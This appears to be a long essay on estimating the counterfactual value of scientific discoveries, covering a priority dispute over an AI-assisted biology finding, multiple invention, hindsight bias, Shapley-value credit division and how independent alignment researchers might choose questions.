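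A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026, from the New York Times) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He says that his group identified the repeats and the partner protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had published none of this. However, it had used Claude for code, manuscripts and administrative work, and had given it drafts of Mestre's dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes.

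Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. The first point doesn't contradict Mestre, who agrees that he hadn't published.

The evidence that Mestre's group knew first is fairly good. The New York Times reviewed Slack messages, figures and records of his conversations with Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the Times that he and others had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years. The patent filing supports an early date for the enzymes, though not necessarily for the repeats beside them. Part of the system was public even earlier. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper that described one such enzyme and a stretch of non-coding DNA next to it. Anthropic's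 claim to novelty therefore depends on the repeats, the partner gene and the idea that the three parts belong together.

The evidence that Mestre's work reached Anthropic's agents is much weaker. He points out that the agents found the systems quickly, even though the systems are rare and their repeats are hard to tell from random sequence, and that the agents analysed the same 2022 experiment his group had used. But the experiment's data were public, and he grants that coincidences happen. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries a CNN report, he says he cannot show that the company took his work. He suggests that either his material got into the model's training or, more plausibly in his view, Anthropic's scientists gave the search more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

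Anthropic could make that second explanation much easier to test by releasing its exact prompts, which its September report did not include. The company did say that it gave the agents five example enzymes to start from. The first explanation is harder for outsiders to test, because a transcript can show an agent noticing a row of repeats but not what the model had learned in training. They have to rely on Anthropic's account of that.

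If the agents did work independently, other biologists still first learned of the system on 23 September, even though Mestre had found it earlier. How much sooner they learned of it because of the agents depends on when his group would have published. He had a draft and had just finished his doctorate, so the wait might have been only a few months, but he had known about the enzymes since 2022 without publishing. If his material did guide the search, Anthropic's announcement depended on his group's work, and the two findings were not a multiple discovery.

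Mestre has since begun moving his projects off Claude, and Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that many scientists may now hesitate to give such tools unpublished results. Independent alignment researchers have more reason than most to hesitate, because the companies whose assistants they use to write code and drafts also employ teams working on the same problems. The researchers' chat histories could help prove when they had an idea, but could also make it harder to show that a company found the same thing independently.

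## Survivorship and hindsight in reconstructing who was first

Even an honest reconstruction with good records can go wrong. Finished work is far more likely to leave a record than abandoned work, so conclusions drawn only from surviving records suffer from survivorship bias. The person doing the reconstruction also knows the outcome, which makes it look more predictable than it was. Many of the resulting errors make a finding look easier to replace than it was and so lower the estimate of its counterfactual value, but some raise it.

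### Lists without a denominator

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260. These lists show that not every discovery needs one particular genius. But as Clancy points out, they don't show how often multiple discovery happens, because the compilers did not start from a defined set of discoveries. Ogburn and Thomas's 150 multiples would be 15% of all the discoveries in the histories they used if those histories covered 1,000, but 1.5% if they covered 10,000.

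Their list also includes discoveries made far apart in time. It pairs Girolamo Saccheri, in 1733, with Nikolai Lobachevsky, in 1840, for one result in non-Euclidean geometry. Anyone who treats the list's length as evidence that discoveries usually come in quick succession will therefore underestimate counterfactual value twice over.

Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, supplied a denominator. He took Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, kept the 190 or so that date from 1800 to 1970, and checked whether each had more than one inventor. He accepted three kinds of evidence:

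- Somebody else had described the idea, with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked.
- Somebody else had made a serious attempt to build it on a plausible principle, even if the attempt failed.
- Somebody else had succeeded or come close.

Potter tried to exclude copies. He did not count Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, for example, because Hancock apparently started only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. When historians called two efforts independent, Potter generally accepted their judgment.

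Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55%) were multiples of some kind, and 72 (38%) had more than one success or near-success. These rates varied little by decade or type of invention. They are many times the 2–3% that Clancy suggests for scientific papers. Potter suspects the gap comes partly from his sample, since the timeline includes only inventions with a profound and lasting effect on history. He adds that minor inventions would be hard to study the same way because hardly anyone has written about them.

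His rates are also weak evidence about delay, because he set no limit on the time between inventors. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a first experimental jet engine in 1937, so losing either man might have delayed that stage by only months. But Potter also counts the transistor, which Bell Labs sought to patent in 1948, because Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent on a similar idea in 1926. Samuel Morse began work on the telegraph in 1832, apparently unaware that Francisco Salvá had proposed an electric one in 1804. Potter has published his classifications, so somebody could add the dates and calculate what share of the inventions had a second success within a year. That would come close to the survey Wentworth wanted, and the share would presumably be well below 38%.

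A broader count suggests that simultaneous invention has become rarer. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* compares the claims in over 11 million US patents from 1836 to 2023 and finds that inventions have become less alike. It also finds a 98% fall in the rate of patent interferences, the proceedings that decided between rival inventors. Changes in the patent office's procedures could explain some of that fall, and the paper also reports that representing the same text in other ways can reverse the result on similarity. If the trend is real, though, nineteenth-century lists make today's ordinary inventions look more replaceable than they are.

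### Important problems attract more groups

Potter's explanation for his high rates has support from structural biology. Hill and Stein (2024), in *Race to the Bottom*, start with a model in which two scientists decide whether to enter a project and how long to spend on it. The value of the finished work is

> value = potential × quality(time spent)

where potential is how important the answer would be if somebody did the work perfectly. More time improves quality, by less and less, but it also raises the risk of being scooped, and the winner gets a larger share of the value than the runner-up. Scientists invest more in trying to enter high-potential projects. Each therefore faces a greater threat from rivals and has more reason to stop early.

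To test the model, Hill and Stein needed to know how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They used facts available beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations the structure would receive. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. Those at the 90th percentile were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race. Teams finished these proteins' structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality on technical measures such as resolution.

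Promising proteins might be harder to solve. Hill and Stein checked this in several ways. Human proteins attract more competition than others and are slightly less complex on average, yet their structures were more than 0.2 standard deviations worse. The drop in quality was smaller among structural genomics groups, which receive federal money to solve a wide variety of proteins and publish only about 20% of their structures in journals. If difficulty were the whole explanation, those groups should have shown the same drop as everyone else.

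Famous results do have more rivals, and an estimate of a famous result's value should account for them. The mistake is to apply the same rate of rivals to ordinary results. Sparse autoencoders, emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting are familiar examples of multiples in alignment partly because many people cared about them. They give little idea of how often a modest post about one model's behaviour has a rival, and anyone who generalises from them will probably set the value of such a post too low.

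Comparing dates is harder when racing lowers the quality of the work. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment. Assuming $100,000 a structure, Hill and Stein estimated that these repeats had cost between $1.9 billion and $5.5 billion since 1971, and their 2025 published version widened the range to $1.5–8.8 billion. If a group publishes two months earlier because it is racing, and somebody then has to redo the work, treating the hurried result as equal to a careful one overstates how much everyone gained from the earlier date.

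### Rivals who failed, stopped or hurried

A list of multiples names the people who succeeded. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, observes that we usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. He wanted to warn funders who saw parallel projects as waste. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups attack a problem and each has a 10% chance of solving it within a year. On average, two will succeed, and the result will look as if it was bound to come. But the chance of at least one success depends on the crowd:

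> 20 groups: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%
> 5 groups: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%
> 1 group: 10%

A funder who saw only the two successes might conclude that one group would have been enough. Ignoring the failures makes each group's effort seem less valuable than it was.

Projects that stopped because of the first publication have the opposite effect, making the first group look more necessary than it was. If a team was two months from the same result and gave up after reading about it, the record lists one discoverer where there would soon have been two. In structural biology this loss is small for finished work, since Hill and Stein found that scooped teams are only 2.6% less likely to publish. But a project abandoned halfway may leave only a private folder of code.

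Some potential rivals never start work on a problem. Merton (1968), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, cites James Watson's memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure, which describes what Watson took to be an English custom of treating a research problem as private territory. If people avoid a problem because a respected group has claimed it, that group is partly the reason it has no rivals. Without the group, somebody else might have taken up the problem, so the counterfactual value of the group's finding is again lower than the record suggests.

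Watson's memoir also shows how a rival can change the pace of research. In early 1953 he and Francis Crick learned that Linus Pauling had proposed a structure for DNA that they could see was wrong. They expected him to notice his mistake soon, so they went back to building models. They published the right structure in April.

When both groups hurry, the gap between their publication dates understates what each of them contributed. In a hypothetical case, group A would have published on 1 June and group B on 1 September, but they hear of each other in the spring, and A publishes on 1 May and B on 20 May, 19 days apart. Without A, group B would have had no reason to hurry, and the result would have come on 1 September, four months later than it did. Without B, it would have come on 1 June, so B brought the result forward by a month even though it published second. A reader with only the two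 papers would estimate A's contribution at 19 days and B's at zero. The groups may have saved some of this time by lowering quality, and Merton mentions a stream of premature papers meant to establish a claim.

### Why a singleton is hard to confirm

*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which makes singletons the cases that need explaining. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton treats singletons as forestalled multiples, in which publication stopped the other discoverers before they finished. Merton cites scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence. That anxiety shows that scientists believe they have rivals, which is some evidence that the rivals exist, but the belief can be mistaken.

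Once a finding is published, rivals can no longer reach it independently. A lack of second discoverers therefore cannot count against the hypothesis that every finding with only one known discoverer had a rival close behind. Assuming that such a rival always existed would lead us to underestimate counterfactual value, while assuming that no known rival means no rival would lead us to overestimate it.

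A reader who replied to Wentworth's request for highly counterfactual discoveries argued that a singleton is hard to verify unless people neglected it for a long time, as they did Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance. If nobody knows about a result, its publication can't discourage anyone from looking for it, so the time until somebody finds it again is a fair measure of how much later the discovery would have come without the first discoverer. The same is true of unpublished results. Henry Cavendish left many discoveries in his notes, and other scientists later made them without having seen those notes.

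| Result | Found, but not widely known | Found again | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law of electrical resistance now named after Georg Ohm | Cavendish, 1781 | Ohm, 1827 | 46 years |
| Laws of inheritance | Mendel, 1866 | Several botanists, 1900 | 34 years |
| Public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |

These waits are much longer than the months in the third premise, but the cases are far from a random sample. A result that people ignored for three weeks before somebody else found it would never become a famous story of neglect. At the other extreme, if Cavendish's notes contained something that nobody has rediscovered, historians might not recognise it.

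Mendel's work doesn't seem to have had much counterfactual impact, because others rediscovered it before anyone used it. The neglect of his paper lets us measure the delay before rediscovery, but it also kept the discovery from doing much good. If biologists had taken up the paper in 1866, the evidence suggests that Mendel might have brought genetics forward by as much as 34 years.

Neglected alignment work would make a useful sample. For example, a group might publish a result in 2025 without having seen a 2021 forum post that contained it but had few readers and no citations. The gap between the two would be some evidence of how long the field would have waited for the result without the first discovery. Somebody could search for such pairs, but they would need to check that the old post really contains the result.

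### Knowing the outcome

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, which reported experiments on how knowing an event's outcome changes people's judgment of how likely it was. Participants read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about what had happened. For each of the other groups, the account ended by stating that a different one of the four outcomes had occurred, so most of these endings were false. Participants in these groups had to say how likely each outcome had been on the evidence in the account.

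Participants still tended to rate the ending they had read as more likely than the uninformed group did. People who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Participants also found different details of the account relevant depending on which ending they had read.

Trying to ignore the outcome did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. In a third, he asked them how people who didn't know it had answered. In both cases their answers leaned towards the outcome they had read. In a separate 1975 study, he and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow and later to recall their predictions. The students tended to remember being more confident than they had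 been about the things they believed had happened.

A reviewer who asks whether a published method was about to appear anyway is much like Fischhoff's informed participants. Suppose that, before seeing the result, she would have given another group a 34% chance of finding the method within a year. At a constant discovery rate, that implies an average wait of 29 months. If knowing the result raises her estimate to 57%, the implied wait falls to 14 months, so hindsight alone has halved her estimate of the delay. Other researchers' memories can mislead her in the same direction, because someone who once considered the idea may sincerely remember being nearly sure it would work.

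Half a century after publishing special relativity, Einstein wrote that, in retrospect, the theory had been ripe for discovery in 1905. He knew the field as well as anyone, but even his opinion is open to doubt because he was judging with hindsight.

Wentworth's short trial with GPT-4 ran into a related difficulty. The model classed almost every discovery as one that would have come soon anyway, and a test that gives the same answer for nearly every case has little value even when most of its answers are right. Suppose a model gives this verdict for 98% of the discoveries that really were about to arrive and for 95% of those that were not. Someone who started at 50% should then move only to

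> 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

The wording of the request may also matter. Another reader asked Claude and Gemini for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He had to remove many entries from their long list, including CRISPR, because he already knew they had several independent discoverers. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better. To check, one can ask a model the same question about a mix of well-documented discoveries, some that nobody else was close to making and some that had several independent discoverers, and see whether its answers differ between the two groups.

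### Reading later ideas into earlier texts

In a 1967 essay on the history of sociological theory, Merton distinguished three ways an old text can resemble a new finding. In a genuine earlier discovery, the two are the same in substance. In an anticipation, they overlap, but the earlier author did not draw the same implications. In an adumbration, the old text only vaguely foreshadows the later idea. Merton warned against hunting for such resemblances and then announcing that nothing is new. Each resemblance seems to add an earlier discoverer, which makes the actual discovery look less valuable than it was.

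Another reply to Wentworth illustrates the risk. The reader credited the Roman poet Lucretius with a version of the survival of the fittest, quoting a passage in which the young earth produces many kinds of monsters and those that cannot feed themselves or breed die out. Someone who already knows Darwin's theory will see natural selection in this, although the passage only describes ready-made kinds dying out. It does not explain how small inherited differences could turn one species into another, which a biologist would have needed.

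Even with two technical documents to compare, it can be hard to judge whether they describe the same invention. Lilienfeld's design and the first Bell Labs transistor are both solid-state amplifiers, but they work differently. Lilienfeld's design uses an electric field to control how easily a current flows through a thin solid layer, while the transistor relied on charges entering a crystal through closely spaced metal contacts. Potter thinks that the materials of the 1920s would almost certainly not have allowed a working version of Lilienfeld's design. In 1964 an article in *Physics Today* drew attention to the similarity between the devices. Johnson (1964), in *More on the solid state amplifier and Dr. Lilienfeld*, replied that the article left readers thinking the devices were essentially the same and doubting whether the transistor patents had been rightly granted. Potter includes Lilienfeld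 as evidence that somebody else could think of the idea, but does not regard him as a co-inventor.

A recent example is Betley's finding that training on insecure code does not make a model misaligned when the data presents the code as educational. Both papers on inoculation prompting treat this as an early case of the technique, but in Merton's terms it looks more like an anticipation. Betley's team used the educational data as a comparison, to find out what caused the misalignment. A developer who read the paper when it came out would still have had to realize that using similar framing deliberately could prevent other bad habits.

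Old forum posts are especially easy to misread because they are short, speculative and numerous. If a forum holds 10,000 posts with loose suggestions about training, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of resembling a particular later finding, about ten will resemble it by luck. A reader could take "perhaps we should show models bad behaviour on purpose" as a prediction of inoculation prompting, but could equally take it as a prediction of several techniques that don't work. A stricter test is to give the post to a competent person who hasn't seen the later paper and ask them, based on the post, which experiment to run and what result to expect. If they can't say, the post is poor evidence of an earlier discovery.

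### How to reconstruct a case fairly

The funder in the invented case could use the following procedure to find out what the researcher's post of 3 March added. It works best soon after publication, before knowing the outcome changes what people remember.

She should first write the claim as a sentence that a document can clearly meet or fail to meet, such as "a classifier trained on a model's internal activity detects concealed knowledge with at least 90% accuracy on new questions". Far too many earlier texts would meet a vaguer claim like "interpretability can help with honesty". She has to keep the wording fixed while she searches, because it is tempting to loosen it for one candidate and tighten it for another.

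Then she can look for each group's earliest draft, notebook entry or saved result that satisfies the sentence. The date a group became interested in the topic doesn't count. Any private records the company points to need the same checks as other claims of unpublished precedence.

To find hidden rivals, she should ask groups in the area whether they had been working on the method, how far they had got and why they stopped. If a team stopped after the method failed, that suggests the problem was hard, but a team that stopped after reading the post might have made the finding instead. She can also use the grant applications she received before 3 March. The applicants didn't know the outcome, and they described projects they later dropped as well as ones they finished.

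Next, she can check for contact between the groups by listing shared mentors, talks, reviewers and early readers, then asking each side separately what it knew about the other and whether that changed its plans. The answers may be unreliable even when people are trying to be modest. Merton found that when a biography describes a scientist as indifferent to priority, a priority dispute often turns up a few pages later. One of his examples is the surgeon William Halsted. Halsted's biographer called him indifferent to priority, but Halsted insisted in a letter that he had anticipated a rival's work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years.

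Suppose the funder learns that a university team had working code and stopped on 5 March after seeing the post. It thinks that it needed another three months. She gives it a 60% chance of having finished, and guesses that if it had failed, the method would have appeared about a year after the post. She then repeats the calculation with less optimistic numbers, doubling the team's three months and allowing three years for anyone else:

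> shorter estimate: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.6 months
> longer estimate: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 36 = 18 months

With neither the researcher nor the company, the expected delay is therefore about seven to 18 months. With the company but not the researcher, it is three weeks if the company had always planned to publish on 24 March, or about eight weeks if a manager moved the date forward from 1 May after hearing about her project.

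The funder should report the spread as well as the averages. By her own figures, there is a 60% chance that the delay without both would have been three to six months and a 40% chance that it would have been one to three years.

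## Dividing credit when no single group was necessary

In the version of the invented case where a third group would have published the detection method in June, the researcher's counterfactual value is 2 units and the company's is 0. Together they added 10 units, so 8 units are credited to neither of them.

Nuño Sempere, in *Shapley values* (2019), finds the same puzzle in the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz each have a counterfactual impact of zero, although between them they invented it.

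The total can also come out too high. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) describes two people whose actions together save two lives, though neither would have saved anyone alone. Each person therefore has a counterfactual value of two lives, which makes four in all.

The arithmetic is right in all these cases. Each figure measures what would be lost if one participant were removed and everyone else stayed, so the figures need not add up to the total contribution. It is a mistake to add the zeros and conclude that the groups together contributed nothing, because they can contribute a lot together even when each adds little to what the others would have done.

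### Parfit on acts that matter together

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed both kinds of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on five mistakes in moral mathematics. The first mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Parfit imagines 100 trapped miners. Four people can save them by standing on a platform that works a lift. One of the four, whom a fifth person is ready to replace, could instead save ten other people by himself. If he counts his share of the miners as 25 lives, he will stay, and the ten will die. He should go, because the miners will survive either way.

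That case supports the argument that a replaceable group adds little, but Parfit's account of the "second mistake" in moral mathematics counts against it. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation*, by Petersson, describes the mistake as thinking that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act matter. According to Petersson, Parfit relies mainly on intuitions about sets of acts that over-determine a harm, meaning that fewer acts would have caused it. In one of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given the other, but Parfit holds that both acted wrongly because together they killed him. Similarly, he holds that an act that helps nobody by itself can still be what someone ought to do, because it belongs to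 a set of acts that together help people.

To exclude bystanders, Parfit counts only the smallest group of people who would have prevented the outcome if they had all acted differently. Here that group is the researcher and the company, since without them the method would not have appeared before June. A blogger who praised both papers is not in the group. Parfit's rule is a reason to credit the pair with all 10 units, but it doesn't provide a way to divide them.

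### The Shapley value

Sempere would divide them with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine the participants joining one at a time, each receiving credit for whatever their arrival adds. A participant's Shapley value is the average of this marginal contribution over all the orders in which they could join. For participant i out of n,

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

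The sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of people in S, v(S) is the value S would produce alone, and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i, and the second is the value i adds by joining them.

Compared with waiting until June, the researcher alone would add 10, the company alone 8 because it is later, and both together 10.

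| Order of joining | Researcher adds | Company adds |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, then company | 10 | 0 |
| Company, then researcher | 2 | 8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 4 |

The researcher receives the two units that her three-week lead was worth, and she and the company split the other eight equally, so she gets 6 and the company gets 4. If nobody else would have found the method for four years, she and the company together added 85 units. Her counterfactual value is still 2, but the same calculation gives her 43.5 and the company 41.5. A funder who thinks the two cases equally likely can average them, which gives about 24.8 for the researcher and 22.8 for the company.

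Four conditions together determine the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the joint value.
- Symmetry: participants who would add the same to every group get the same share.
- Linearity: if the value has two separate parts, each participant's share of the whole is the sum of their shares of the parts.
- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

The first two conditions are enough to give Newton and Leibniz half the value each. The null-player condition doesn't follow from the other three, although Sempere suggests it does. Splitting the value equally among everyone on the list, including people who did nothing, satisfies the other three conditions but violates this one.

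### Objections to the Shapley value as a measure of credit

One reader of *Leading The Parade* called the Shapley value arbitrary and asked why it should give every coalition the same weight. Another replied that averaging removes the effect of who happened to join first, though "tastes may differ". The Shapley value gives equal weight to each order in which the groups could join, not to each coalition. The Banzhaf index does weight all coalitions equally, but its shares often don't add up to the total value. If any one of ten groups could have produced a result alone, the index gives each group 1/512 of the value, or about 2% for all ten combined.

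Giving half the weight to an order that never occurred is also odd, since everyone knows the researcher published first. The example does reward her for the value of being early, but anyone who wants a further bonus for priority itself has to give up one of the four conditions. *Shapley values II* (Sempere, 2020) outlines an impossibility theorem for dividing credit, similar to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable demands. If every method has some flaw, people have to decide which flaw they mind least.

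Merging or splitting participants changes the shares, which is a more practical problem. The reader who defended the averaging conceded this. Suppose the company's paper came from a team of 20.

| How the company's team counts | Researcher | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| One participant | 6 | 4 |
| 20 people, all of them indispensable | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 people, any of whom could have done it alone | 2.4 | 7.6 |

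In the second row, the company's result exists only once all 20 have joined, so the researcher nearly always joins before then. In the third row, she has 20 rivals instead of one. Sempere found a similar effect with a charity that sends vaccination reminders in India. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten indispensable organisations.

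The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. Suppose the June group dropped its project when it read the researcher's post, and that the method would have taken four years if none of the three had worked on it. If the June group counts as a participant, there are 85 units to divide. The researcher gets 31, the company 29, and the June group 25, even though it never published its result. If the June group is treated as part of the background, the researcher and the company have only 10 units to share.

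A critic gave Sempere a more far-fetched example, in which a bus driver drives off a cliff, Superman carries the bus to its destination early, and the driver gets half the credit. Sempere accepted that choosing whom to count was harder than he had thought. He suggested counting only people with similar aims, or only people whose decisions could change in response to one's own.

### Choosing what to do

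Sempere recommends that people maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual value. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If both fund the joint project, each has a counterfactual value of 15, which looks better than 10, even though the separate projects would have produced 20 in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 in the joint project and 10 in the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to choose the separate projects.

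But counterfactual reasoning does not require Alice and Bob to fund the joint project. If Alice expects Bob to fund a separate one, her $1,000 would achieve nothing in the joint project, so she should fund a separate one too. The problem is that neither knows the other's plans.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that Sempere's advice can also make things worse. If Bob has already paid his half of a joint project, Alice can add 15 units by completing it or 10 by going elsewhere. Crediting herself with only half of the 15, she would compare 7.5 with 10 and make the wrong choice. One reply was that Bob's payment is by then a fixed circumstance. Only Alice is still deciding, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual value and she would complete the project. The formula then gives the right answer, but she first has to work out whose decisions are still open. Another reply was that large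 funders deal with one another repeatedly and adjust their spending, so fewer decisions are fixed than it seems.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* applies the problem to parallel research, with Covid-19 vaccines as the example. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%. If each team values its work by that chance, the three figures add up to 37.5%, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. A critic in the replies supposed that success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2.

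| Teams that try | Chance of at least one success | Expected benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Three | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

A team that expects both of the others to go ahead would add 1 unit at a cost of 2, so it should stay out. If all three reason like this, nobody tries. If they use Shapley values instead, each team's share is worth a third of a unit after costs, so all three try, which is one team too many. The critic proposed that the teams talk and agree on who stays out.

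If they cannot talk, they could each try with the same probability. The best probability is 59%, which gives an expected net benefit of about 1.7. This approach resembles the view of the reader who called Shapley values arbitrary. That reader preferred decision theories in which, roughly, people choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. People can use such a theory to choose an action without deciding who deserves credit for the result.

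The vaccine post's author eventually conceded to a commenter that Shapley values were the wrong tool. He still thought that telling people to make better counterfactual estimates didn't solve the problem of cooperation, and the example of the three teams supports this. Each team could estimate its counterfactual value perfectly, given what it expected of the others, and all three could still stay at home.

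### Rewarding finished work

Rewards for finished work affect what people do next. Suppose the researcher's and the company's projects cost 3 units each. A funder who paid for counterfactual value would pay the researcher 2 and the company 0. If both groups foresaw this, neither would start, and the 10 units of value would be lost. Paying their Shapley values, 6 to the researcher and 4 to the company, would cover the cost of both projects, but the funder would also be paying for a second project that only added a check on the first.

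A prize for alignment research raised a related problem. In *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next*, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev (2018) announced that they had divided $15,000 among five of 37 entrants. The first prize of $5,000 went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper on how a learning agent's goals can differ from its designers' intentions. One commenter saw no point in rewarding the 67-page paper, which was already under way, if the aim was to stimulate research that would not otherwise have happened.

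The main reply appears to come from Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who funded the prize, since its writer says a stricter rule would leave the money with him instead of a researcher. He wanted good alignment work to be funded consistently, and did not think saving money on work already under way would help. He also expected that under that rule every winner would need to make it look plausible that the prize had caused their work, which would make it very hard to tell when it had. Another commenter suggested rewarding usefulness alone unless somebody found a way to select for counterfactual work without strange side effects.

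They were discussing whether the prize caused the work, not whether another group would have produced the same result, but the worry about pretence applies to both questions. If a funder pays only for results without a rival, researchers have a reason not to look for rivals and to keep quiet about any they find. The funder in the invented case would then get less candid answers when she asked other groups how close they had been.

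According to LessWrong's history of the prize, its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. One reader thought it had failed because it mostly rewarded people who would have done their work anyway, and said that entering had come to seem pointless. Another argued that paying established researchers can take over a year to attract new ones, who first have to see that the money is reliable. The prize ended in 2019, so it hardly tested that theory. The organisers also blamed the prize's lack of prestige and the time it took to run, and either could explain the fall in entries.

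### Learning which methods succeed

A scooped project can provide nearly as much evidence about a research method as the winning project. If two groups use the same method and both solve the problem, the method has succeeded twice in two attempts. An observer who scores the second group at zero ignores half the evidence. The order of publication may also have little to do with method. When Irvine and Leiden raced to publish a protein structure, the publication process accounted for eight of the nine weeks between them.

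To compare methods, one needs to know how many groups tried each, how many of them failed, and what resources the attempts used. Splitting the credit 6 to 4 doesn't help, because a method is no less reliable when another group also succeeds. More narrowly, Wentworth wants to know which methods reach results that nobody else is close to. For that purpose, a quick second discovery counts against both groups' methods, even if each group deserves half the credit.

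### Whether replaceability excuses harm

The reader who doubted that more than about five people could have found calculus saw a parallel with blame. As this reader understood it, Anthropic denies direct responsibility for AI risk partly because other laboratories would build larger models anyway. The reader doubted that they would, since regulation might bring about a pause, but would still blame Anthropic for the risks it took even if other laboratories did build them.

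In a similar case from Sempere's post, ten people separately recreate GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, and make it freely available. The first release is enough to do all the damage, which he puts at 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual damage is zero, because the other nine would have caused the same damage anyway, but the Shapley value assigns a million units to each.

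The Shapley value matches the reader's view that each company bears more blame when there are three leading laboratories than when there are hundreds. It does not match the reader's other feeling, that people should not take such risks however replaceable they are. If 1,000 people had released the model, each would be responsible for only 10,000 units of damage for doing the same thing. Parfit's view of the two shooters doesn't have this consequence, since adding a third shooter would not make what the first two did less wrong.

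"Someone else would have done it" is also a factual claim, and it needs the same checks as the claim that a discovery was about to arrive anyway. It is true only if the others would have done the same thing about as soon, and without the first company's encouragement. AI companies watch one another closely, so one company's decision to go ahead may be part of the reason its rivals do. A company might have a better defence if its rivals would have acted more recklessly, but then it has to show that it is safer than they are. By the same standard, a company that disclaims risks because its rivals would have created them anyway cannot take full credit for safety findings that those rivals would have published anyway.

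## Choosing what to work on as an independent researcher

In April, the researcher in the invented case has to tell a funder what she wants to do next. She should judge her last choice of question by what she could have known when she made it in October, before either group had a result. She may feel that she chose the wrong question because the company's paper came out three weeks after her post, but that happened long after she had to choose.

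### The delay to expect

Suppose that in October she saw a 30% chance that another group would publish the method about three weeks after her, and a 70% chance that nobody else would for two years. If she succeeded, she could expect to bring the method forward by

> 0.3 × 0.7 months + 0.7 × 24 months ≈ 17 months

She brought the finding forward by only three weeks. If her October estimates were reasonable, the choice was still a good one, and she should make similar choices again. A poor choice can also turn out well, as when someone joins ten other groups on a fashionable question and is the only one to finish because the others lose their funding. Nobody else produces that finding, but most people who made the same choice would have several rivals.

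When a rival turns up, that is some evidence about her estimates. If each project has a 30% chance of having a rival, at least two out of five will have one nearly half the time, so two shouldn't worry her. All five would have rivals only about once in 400 times, and she should then conclude that more people think the way she does than she had supposed.

To compare new questions, she can use the steady-benefit model:

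> expected value = benefit per year × expected delay in years × chance of success

Suppose an independent researcher is choosing between a crowded question and a neglected one. The answer to the crowded question is worth 100 units a year. She has a 50% chance of finding it, and if she does, it comes two months earlier than it otherwise would. The answer to the neglected question is worth only 20 units a year, and she has a 10% chance of finding it, but nobody else is likely to find it for four years.

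> crowded: 100 × 2/12 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3 units
> neglected: 20 × 4 × 0.1 = 8.0 units

The crowded question is slightly ahead, but if her chance on the neglected one is 11%, its value is 8.8 units and it moves ahead. If the delay on the crowded question is seven weeks instead of two months, the crowded question's value falls to 6.7. Nobody can tell a 10% chance from an 11% chance in advance, so she should treat the two questions as tied and look for considerations that change the figures by a factor of two or more.

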